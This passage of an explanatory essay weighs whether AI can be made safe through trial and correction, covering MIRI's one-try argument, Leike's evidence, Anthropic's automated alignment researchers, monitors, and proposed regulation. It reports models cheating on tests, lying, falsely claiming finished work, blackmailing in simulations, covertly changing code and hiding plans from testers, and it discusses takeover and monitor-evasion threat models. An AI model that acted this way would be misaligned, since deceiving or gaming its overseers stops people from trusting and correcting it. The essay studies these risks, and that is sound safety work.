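Yampolskiy's own remedy has the same difficulty. He says that a pause isn't enough and that people must never build general superintelligence. But if a permanent ban has a 1% chance of failing each year, it will more likely than not fail within 69 years. He could reasonably reply that governments might discover and stop a secret project before it succeeded. But then a safeguard can fail without causing a catastrophe, and developers hope to catch an AI's errors in the same way. Koçak and colleagues compare his reasoning with that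 of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who expects countermeasures to keep pace with new dangers. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people can recover from its failures.

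## Whether trial and correction can make AI safe

LeCun expects people to make AI safe the way they made flying safe, by building machines, studying what goes wrong and improving the next ones. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, an interview he gave as chief AI scientist at Meta, he compares the scenario in the usual warnings about superintelligence to building the first transatlantic jet in 1960 and filling it with a thousand passengers without a test flight, which no sensible engineer would do. He says anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but building one that doesn't takes expertise, and airliners became very safe only after decades of fine-tuning.

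The first jet airliner, the British Comet, is a good example of trial and correction. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air within three months, killing 56 people. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure until it burst. They concluded that metal fatigue had cracked the skin near openings such as windows, and manufacturers used this finding when designing later airliners.

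For trial and correction to work with AI, dangerous failures must appear early enough for people to study them, humanity must survive them, and the lessons must still apply to more powerful systems. When a Comet airliner broke up, it killed only the people on board, and metal fatigue works the same way in larger aircraft. Even so, TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers.

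Trial and correction can be very dangerous even if it eventually produces a very safe system. Suppose developers must see N serious failures before they know how to build a safe system, and each failure independently has probability q of being catastrophic. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then (1 − q)ᴺ. If N is 100, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about one in 10,000 when q is one in a million, and about 63% when q is one in a hundred.

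LeCun thinks q is practically zero. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI safety*, he says that getting AI slightly wrong may hurt some people, as cars and aeroplanes have, but "will not wipe out humanity". He gave TIME two reasons. The first is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and he cites orangutans as clever animals without one. The second is that designers can hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks people can write these guardrails much as they write laws.

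Neither the lack of a wish to dominate nor hard-wired guardrails would be very reassuring. Resources and control are useful for almost any goal, so an AI could seek them without that wish. Orangutans are critically endangered largely because people cleared their forests, mostly for timber and farmland. Hard-wired guardrails need a precise definition of harm, which nobody has managed to write, and an AI might find loopholes in them, as people regularly do in laws.

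### Control through training

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more detailed case for optimism in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1% and called it "a tail risk worth considering", according to Steven Byrnes's reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. That is lower than most forecasts from people who worry about AI, but Bengio said he could not accept that figure.

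Someone training a dog can reward good behaviour but can't adjust its brain directly, as developers do with a neural network's weights during training. Pope argues that this gives developers much better control, even if they don't know how the network works inside.

Belrose and Pope also think that networks learn human values early. Values appear throughout the text that models learn from, and almost everyone understands them, so they can't be extremely complicated. A system should therefore start to base its decisions on human values before it becomes able to destroy civilisation. If this is right, no system capable of causing the worst failures would be misaligned, so people would never have to survive them.

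Soares answered in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that nobody doubts a superintelligence will know what people want, and that the hard part is making it care. Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay, which was about the values a network uses to make decisions as well as what it knows.

*IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end and usually missed it. Training had adjusted every weight and still produced the wrong goal, because "get the coin" and "reach the end" had earned the same reward. But putting the coin in random places during training helps the agent learn the intended goal. The experiment is evidence against the idea that access to the weights is enough, but it supports the idea that developers can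 correct a failure once they have seen it.

### Leike's evidence from 2025

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who previously led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, gives more recent evidence in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He recalls being nervous early in 2025 because companies had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and the resulting models cheated on programming tests and lied. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates, though Anthropic removed most of this behavior before release. Leike described his worries in an internal memo that he now says didn't age well.

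Leike's main measure is automated auditing. One model puts the model under test in a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another model grades the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. Leike says OpenAI's and Google's models also improved.

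The fixes were often simple. Anthropic added some examples, training scenarios and artificial reward-model data to stop models from blackmailing people or doing similar harm in simulated office work. The rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero in Sonnet 4.5 and was still that low when he wrote. Anthropic also found training data that made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests. After removing it, the researchers measured less test recognition and less misalignment, which is some evidence that the improvement did not come only from models recognising tests.

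This is good evidence that developers can find and fix the failures of current models, but weaker evidence about failures they haven't yet measured. Eastern Eye reports that frontier models covertly changed code, assisted fraud and manipulated information in Anthropic's newer simulated experiments.

Alignment may also be improving too slowly. The overview *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) accepts that more capable models have been better aligned but says the improvement hasn't kept up with the higher stakes. If a model's rate of harmful mistakes falls tenfold while people give it a hundred times as much consequential work, the expected harm still rises tenfold.

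Leike calls the alignment of superintelligence an unsolved problem. Many current methods depend on researchers' ability to read a model's work and judge whether it is good. He argues that people don't have to align superintelligence directly. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves to do it. People could still follow that model's work, and it could then work out how to align its successors.

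Hubinger's remark that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" is compatible with Leike's view. Leike describes an approach that he thinks will probably work, and Hubinger says the company hasn't shown that it will succeed. Given Hubinger's position, his remark is good evidence that Anthropic has no finished solution, but it doesn't show that the approach can't work.

### One critical try

Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues think the route fails at the point where an AI becomes able to overpower people. In MIRI's *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. The argument runs roughly as follows:

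1. Developers make present models behave by trying things, watching them fail and trying again.
2. They do this with models that have no real opportunity to take over.
3. A superintelligence will have that opportunity, and may behave differently because of it.
4. If the developers' methods fail then, they will not be able to try again.

MIRI compares the tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power. Someone who would abuse it has good reason to play nicely. Training can also make the problem worse, because if developers discard every version that shows signs of a dangerous plan, those left may be the ones that hide such plans best.

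The lack of understanding matters because a good theory could replace the missing test. Engineers can predict how a bridge will carry a load that no bridge has carried before. Nobody can make such predictions about a trained network's goals, and Soares doubts that the first theory of them would be right. Newton's mechanics passed its tests for two centuries but failed near the speed of light. Physicists could replace it, but people who relied on a wrong theory of superintelligence might not live to correct it.

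A more capable system also searches more widely, so it finds cases its designers missed, just as an agent would find gaps in Bengio's guardrail by searching. Testing a weaker system may not reveal this problem. If one plan in a million gets a high score through a harmful loophole, an agent that considers only 1,000 plans has a 0.1% chance of finding one, so its developers will probably see nothing wrong.

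*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for an agent that pursues a fixed objective concerned only with outcomes, where the objective is an imperfect copy of what the designer wants. The baseline is an agent that knows nothing about the world, such as a robot run by an untrained network, which falls over and does neither good nor harm. Under the paper's conditions, an agent that is capable enough does much worse than this baseline unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want.

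The result supports MIRI's claim that competence makes a flawed objective dangerous. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results. But the objective in the theorem is fixed, and supporters of trial and correction intend to keep changing it. MIRI replies that an agent pursuing one goal has a reason to stop people from giving it another. Developers would then have to correct the agent before it could resist, so it matters how early the warning signs appear.

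### Space probes, reactors and secure computers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares alignment with three kinds of engineering known to be hard. One is building space probes, most of which engineers can't repair after launch, and tests on Earth never quite match conditions in space. Adler's review of the book, which has the same title, gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Investigators thought the software had probably registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and switched off the engines too early.

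The comparison with space probes is useful because it shows that careful people can fail on the first try for a trivial reason. They can also succeed on the first try, as NASA did in 2012 when it lowered the Curiosity rover to the surface of Mars on cables from a hovering rocket stage, a method it could not fully test on Earth. NASA could rely on well-understood physics, and AI developers have no comparable theory. But developers can run a model millions of times before release and retrain it afterwards, while engineers cannot retrieve a probe after launch.

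The comparison with reactors is about speed and narrow margins. If each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces a next one that is 0.1% larger, and each takes a ten-thousandth of a second, the power rises about 22,000-fold in one second. Operators can control real reactors because under 1% of the neutrons emerge seconds later, which slows the rise in power to roughly 1% a second for the same growth per generation. If the growth per generation exceeds the share of late neutrons, the power can rise without them, too fast for anyone to react.

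Yudkowsky and Soares think AI that improves AI could cross a threshold like a nuclear reactor's. But physicists can calculate a reactor's threshold, and nobody knows whether AI research has one. Each new generation of models also needs chips, electricity and usually months of work. The comparison is too optimistic in one respect, because an AI might look for its operators' mistakes, which a reactor doesn't do.

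Critics quoted in *IABIED Book Review* object that neural networks tolerate errors much better than rockets or security systems do. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model often causes little loss of performance, while swapping a rocket's fuel tank with a fin would destroy the rocket. Networks also tend to get more robust as they get larger. The objection is fair for random damage but much less so for deliberate attacks like those in computer security, since people still find prompts that get well-trained models to break their rules.

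Security teams learn from successful attacks and repair the flaws, so security is an example of trial and correction. The comparison with security supports the one-try argument only if the AI is an opponent and its first success is final, and both conditions are disputed.

### Gradual progress and warning signs

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, agreed with Yudkowsky in 2022 that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but argued that they can learn from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can create small versions of the feared failures, such as a model that deceives its trainers, and test which remedies work. He also expected AI to greatly speed up research before any AI could decisively overpower humanity. But he granted that nothing forces companies to solve the problem before they move on to the next model.

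The disagreement depends heavily on how fast AI improves. MIRI imagines a superintelligence as at least a nation of brilliant scientists working 10,000 times as fast as people, so it would do almost 200 years of thinking each week. Someone who expects superintelligence to arrive soon after human-level AI will expect few useful warnings. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that *The problem* takes such speed for granted. If several years of slightly stronger models come between human-level AI and superintelligence, each model is a chance to discover what the previous fixes missed.

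The events of 2026 are evidence that some failures appear early. The July attack on Hugging Face was serious, but people survived it, studied the records and changed their safeguards. Internal tests also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But that model was more deceptive than its predecessor, which counts against a simple version of Leike's trend. All of these warnings came from models that people caught. MIRI points out that the first models to try deceiving their testers will be bad at it, so observers may wrongly conclude that the behaviour is harmless.

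Warnings help only if people act on them. Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce strong safety cases in time, but he thinks the risk depends heavily on effort. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his estimate that political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%, which is still far above "very unlikely". In contrast, Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW in November that building superintelligence with current methods and understanding "would go catastrophically wrong".

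### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

If AI systems could do alignment research, developers might find and fix failures faster than new models introduce them. Anthropic tested part of this idea in 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten failures to fix, one at a time (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The failures included deception, flattery, power seeking, cheating on a task's scoring rule, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

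For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored each trained model, and the agents shared their results. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use test data, and a monitor read their code to enforce this.

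The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. They combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower result when progress is uneven. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to check whether the improvement was real.

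Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. All ten also improved results on the hidden benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The transfer to larger models is direct but modest evidence that lessons from one model can apply to a stronger one.

The agents did better than 28 human researchers with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method for one of seven failures. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore see this as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison.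 The agents cost about $4 an hour, while each person was paid $150.

Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 fix an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This is close to what Leike's plan needs, a weaker model that helps align a stronger one. But people had already chosen the failures and built the tests, and Opus 4.8 could not overpower anyone.

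Anthropic also notes that some failures may be too rare or too new for any benchmark, and that it didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further reinforcement learning, which is when many of the worrying behaviours arose in 2025. The remaining failure rates are also too high to support a claim of one in a million. If a model originally fails half the time, closing 96% of the gap is a large improvement but still leaves it failing 2% of the time.

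A monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%) from research agents running on Opus 4.8. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it could share the agents' blind spots. In an earlier Anthropic experiment on using weak models to supervise stronger ones, the agents cheated in ways nobody had anticipated. Anthropic concluded that designing good tests, rather than inventing methods, was becoming the bottleneck in alignment research.

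People outside Anthropic have had similar trouble. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at Arcadia Impact, where each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly, and their scores could rise without any progress on the researchers' actual question.

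### Mistakes that nobody catches

Researchers can use benchmarks to settle whether a method closed a gap, but not whether a superintelligence is safe. Four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Bowkis and Buhl, argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that this limit could defeat Leike's plan even if the automated researchers never try to sabotage it.

One worry is about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to judge badly, such as deciding what an honesty test on a current model implies about future models, or combining many pieces of evidence that share assumptions. An overall safety assessment requires both, so it can be badly wrong even if every experiment in it is correct.

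People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think an AI's would be harder to spot. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the proposed remedies for flattery used the same published technique, so an undiscovered drawback of that technique would have affected almost all of them.

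Current models already give some reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. In a similar case, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can catch these lies because they know the task is impossible, which they would not know about a hard problem in alignment.

The plan also involves a chain of handovers, in which each model helps show that the next is safe. If each handover has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten handovers is 40%. To keep that overall chance below one in a million, the chance at each handover would have to be about one in ten million.

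Leike's partial answer is that researchers can make much of alignment research measurable, have models repeat important findings many times, and avoid automating the hardest judgements. *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on better ways to check research, including ways to detect scheming. These measures should reduce ordinary mistakes, but repeating a study helps much less when every repetition shares a mistaken assumption. Leike also concedes that Anthropic spent much of 2025 on tasks of this kind without much progress.

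### Observations that would favour each side

Good behaviour from current models does little to settle the dispute, because both sides expect it. Soares compares it to training squirrels to reproduce and then pointing out that they haven't invented birth control. Nobody expected them to, so their failure to do it says nothing about what cleverer squirrels would do. More useful observations are ones that the two sides would predict differently:

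| Premise | Would favour trial and correction | Would favour the one-try argument |
|---|---|---|
| Failures appear early | New kinds of misbehaviour first appear in clumsy, harmless forms | A serious kind first appears in a model that had passed the relevant tests |
| People survive failures | Developers keep containing failures as models become more capable | Containment gets worse with each generation |
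| Lessons carry over | Fixes from weaker models work unchanged on stronger ones | Old fixes stop working when models gain new abilities |
| AI can help with safety research | Automated reviewers find errors that people deliberately planted | Serious errors keep turning up in assessments that reviewers had approved |

Developers could test the third premise fairly easily. Before training a new model, they could publish the failure rates they expect if they apply the old fixes unchanged, then compare these with the results after training. A long run of accurate predictions across large jumps in ability would be evidence against the claim that nobody understands how training shapes goals. Repeatedly wrong predictions would suggest developers are fixing each model separately without learning much about the next.

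Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares complain that their theory is unfalsifiable, since they can dismiss any success as coming from a model that was too weak. The complaint is only partly fair, because MIRI's argument predicts that models will get better at deceiving testers and that fixes will break as abilities grow, and people can check both before anyone builds a superintelligence. But no experiment on weaker models can directly test how a system behaves when it first has a real chance to take over. Building such a system would test this but put everyone at risk, so anyone who wants to know beforehand has to rely on theory.

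## From a safe design to a safe world

Suppose theory succeeds, and somebody finds a design with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per system. Nine tenths of powerful systems follow it, and the rest each carry a 10% risk. The average risk per system is then

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0100009

or about 1%. The systems that ignore the design account for more than 99.99% of that. Making the safe design a thousand times safer would barely change the total, but raising its share of systems from 90% to 99% would cut the total to about 0.1%.

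The 1% average would be the risk to the world only if a single system, picked at random, decided the outcome. With ten systems, one of which ignores the design, the chance of catastrophe is about 10%. With a hundred systems, ten of which ignore it and fail independently, the chance is about 65%. These figures assume the safe systems do nothing to stop the others. If they prevented nine in ten of the catastrophes the others would cause, the average risk per system would fall to about 0.1%, which is still a thousand times the risk of the safe design.

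### Cost, delay and rivals

Bengio hopes that companies will adopt his design out of self-interest. He told 80,000 Hours that most companies would choose a system that was both safe and capable if they could. Wiblin replied that it depends on the cost. Bengio agreed that using an equally capable predictor to monitor an existing agent would roughly double the computing needed, since companies would have to train two models. If the new model replaced the old one, he expects the cost would stay about the same, because only the training objective and data preparation would change.

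Nobody has tested that estimate at full scale. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by May and expected governments to bring the total into the hundreds of millions, but Bengio thinks that training a full-size model from scratch would take billions. He plans to build a small demonstration to persuade companies or governments to pay for the rest. Wiblin doubted Bengio's claim that the design would be more capable, because if it were, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies are too absorbed in competition to give much attention to a different method.

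Competition also gives companies a reason to skip safeguards that slow them down. Each company may do better by skipping them whatever its rivals do, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Bengio thinks that a demonstration of safe, capable AI would make governments more willing to regulate, because they would no longer fear that safety rules would let another country take the lead. But he expects that some developers would still ignore a safe method, so governments would have to require it.

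The design may also arrive too late. Bengio said the version that can act as an agent might take "more years than months". Suppose it takes three years, and existing systems carry a 0.5% chance of catastrophe per month until then. The chance of catastrophe before the design is ready would be about 16%, even if every company then adopts it and it works perfectly. If an early version, used as a guardrail, cut the monthly risk by a third, the chance would fall to about 11%. Bengio calls this approach an "anytime answer", because the project should have something useful to offer whenever time runs out.

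Bengio himself raised the objection about timing. His refusal to accept even a 1% risk is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make the research more likely to finish in time.

### Misuse and seizure of power

Bengio says technical safety is "not sufficient". The guarantee he wants covers only what an AI does of its own accord. A person who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail, or tell the system to fend for itself. Bengio also says society should decide how much risk the guardrail allows for each kind of harm. In practice, whoever runs the system sets that limit, unless a law or an inspector prevents it.

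He worries most about a small group using AI to rule everyone else. The group could watch the whole population, shape public opinion, find and kill its opponents, and develop weapons that no other country could resist. He thinks such a regime would be much harder to remove than the fascist governments of the last century or the Soviet Union, which lacked comparable technology. A reliable design might make the danger worse, because anyone planning to seize power with today's systems has to worry that the AI will disobey or turn on them, and solving misalignment would remove that worry.

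Bengio wants a coalition of countries, starting with democracies, to develop advanced AI together under a treaty. Members would promise to build it safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate others. Wiblin objected that ten or twenty governments could combine to oppress the rest of the world, or their own citizens, and that companies at least have no armies. Bengio replied that several governments would be harder for one bad member to corrupt than a single government, but did not claim the plan was sure to work. The treaty would also need ways for countries that distrust each other to check that everyone is complying, and he says too few people are working on those.

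### From 50% to 10%, or from 10% to nearly zero

Most researchers in technical AI safety try to improve the kind of AI that companies already build. Wiblin explained their reasoning to Bengio with numbers. If present practices carry a 50% chance of disaster, fixing the worst of them might reduce it to 10%. Wiblin called 10% a preposterous risk, but getting there would remove 40 percentage points of risk. Going from 10% to zero would remove only ten more, so the second step is worth a quarter as much as the first. If disaster means that all eight billion people die, the first step saves 3.2 billion lives on average and the second 0.8 billion.

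Bengio answered that "in the logarithm domain, it's infinitely better". A logarithmic scale measures ratios. Going from 50% to 10% divides the risk by five, while going from 10% to one in a million divides it by 100,000. Zero is infinitely far down the scale. This is a weak reply for a single gamble, because the expected number of deaths depends on the probability, not its logarithm.

Ratios matter more if people take the gamble repeatedly. Suppose every new generation of AI carries the same independent risk:

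| Generations | Total risk at 50% each | Total risk at 10% each | Points saved by going from 50% to 10% | Points saved by going from 10% to nearly zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40 | 10 |
| 5 | 97% | 41% | 56 | 41 |
| 7 | 99% | 52% | 47 | 52 |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 12 | 88 |

From the seventh generation on, the second step is worth more than the first. Wiblin seems to have meant the total risk, which would already include any repetition, and his calculation would then hold. But reducing the risk only to 10% per generation mostly postpones the disaster.

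The sum also leaves out cost. If patching present systems cost $20 billion and the new design cost $2 billion (both prices are invented), patching would save two points per billion dollars and the new design five. But if the new design had only a one-in-five chance of arriving in time, its ten points would shrink to two on average, or one per billion, and patching would be better value.

Wiblin also assumes that patching works before anyone tries the second step. If patching fails and the risk stays at 50%, a design that brings it close to zero lowers it by about 50 percentage points instead of ten. Someone who gives patching an even chance of working should expect the new design to lower the risk by about 30 points, provided it arrives in time and everyone uses it.

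Bengio's better reply was that people can do both. He thinks it would be a mistake to bet everything on what he calls a game of cat and mouse, when developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what companies spend now. Wiblin's calculation ranks the two steps, but it is not a reason to leave the second unfunded. It is more relevant to a researcher who has to choose between the two.

### Who has to show that a system is safe

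Developers have more reason to adopt a safe design if they must show that their systems are safe before going ahead. Anthropic once accepted a version of this requirement, pledging to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The mixed-systems calculation offers some support for that change. If the nine careful developers in ten stop and the tenth continues, every new system carries the 10% risk. But every developer, including the tenth, can use the same excuse to keep going.

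The main federal arrangement in the United States is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems. None of these requires a company to show that a model is safe before training or releasing it. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

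CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. They agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

Illinois has gone further by making audits compulsory. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which mainly requires it to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow that plan and report serious incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds in the plan, so it could pass the audit with a dangerous model as long as it followed the plan. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for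 each later one. The larger penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company these rules cover. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so it covers disasters much smaller than extinction.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require the government to make the case for stopping a model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly, which would give the government some evidence, but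 a model would stay in use if nobody could yet demonstrate its danger.

Experts advising California's governor recommended something closer to the rules for reactors. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under their proposals of 18 November, the state would set the standards, independent testers would check models from training to release, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors, a practice Bengio considers the most dangerous bet companies are making. But these are recommendations, and California's current law mainly requires companies to publish their own safety plans and report incidents.

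The strictest proposal is the statement on superintelligence that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in October 2025. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Hinton, want to ban the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not specify a maximum probability of catastrophe or how many dissenting scientists would prevent a consensus. If experts remain as divided as they are now, the ban would last a long time.

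### The cost of waiting

The argument for putting the burden of proof on developers is that they know the most about their systems and that nobody can reverse a catastrophe. Bengio says people should act with precaution when they can't tell whether a risk is 0.1%, 1% or 90%. Developers also have little reason to look for proof that a model is dangerous if they may run it until somebody proves it dangerous.

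The main objection is that nobody can yet show that superintelligence would be safe, so the rule would amount to a ban of unknown length. TVW reports that some sceptics also expect strict rules to favour tech giants over smaller competitors, and that LeCun considers centralised control of AI the biggest danger. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a related dilemma, in which governments that act too early may get stuck with ineffective policies and those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's current law is meant to address this dilemma by requiring companies to disclose evidence that can inform later rules.

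People could also die because of the delay itself. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of waiting would mean six million more deaths. Waiting a year would save as many people on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points, since six million is 0.075% of the world's eight billion people. Even if superintelligence would prevent every death, a reduction of 0.75 points would be enough to make up for the delay. Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a year of research would remove a tenth of it, should prefer to wait. Waiting makes less sense for someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01%, because even removing all of it would save only 800,000 people on average. The result also depends on whether the extra year makes AI safer.

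### How a risk limit would set the pace

Gan examines what happens when a regulator makes two promises without knowing how much a year of research improves safety. The first is to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI. The second is to ensure that no advance arrives after a set deadline, so that a rival does not take the lead.

In Gan's main scenario, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating the top experts at nearly all mental work in 18 months at full speed. The regulator can add 12 months of delay, for 30 in all. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. At full speed the companies would exceed it after 13 months, and by the end the hazard would be 1.2 a month, which means about a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month.

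Without any new safety knowledge, operating the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety researchers would have to halve that hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. In the scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the companies devote all their computing to safety research, so reaching the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months. If the research is half as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum rises to 34.4 months, and no policy would allow both promises to be kept.

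Gan then looks for a policy that can keep both promises. For the first 12 months, the companies do only safety research. Their computing power quadruples in that year, so they can then follow the original path of development with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. This policy keeps both promises if the research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

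An 8% chance of catastrophe is still too high to call very unlikely, and a much stricter ceiling would slow development much more. With a ceiling of one in a million a month, Gan's formula gives at least about 63 months of safety research at the assumed productivity. The first model in the scenario has a hazard of 0.00235 a month, more than 2,000 times that ceiling, so the companies would have to switch it off before they started. A company with a design as safe as the one Bengio hopes for could go ahead much sooner, because its models' hazard would need to fall far less. A strict ceiling would therefore give companies a commercial reason to adopt such a design.

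Slowing down helps only if people use the time well. One rule Gan studies limits the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer living with each dangerous model. Under a ceiling, weak research leads to long delays instead. The version Gan simulates delays development by 25 months if research is half as productive as assumed, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. In either case, a rival that needed a year to catch up would have taken the lead.

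Gan's figures are judgments rather than measurements, and the model assumes that companies obey the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard. If assessors approved a company after estimating its hazard at 1% a month, but the true hazard were 10% a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year would be about 70%, even though the company had never knowingly exceeded its limit.
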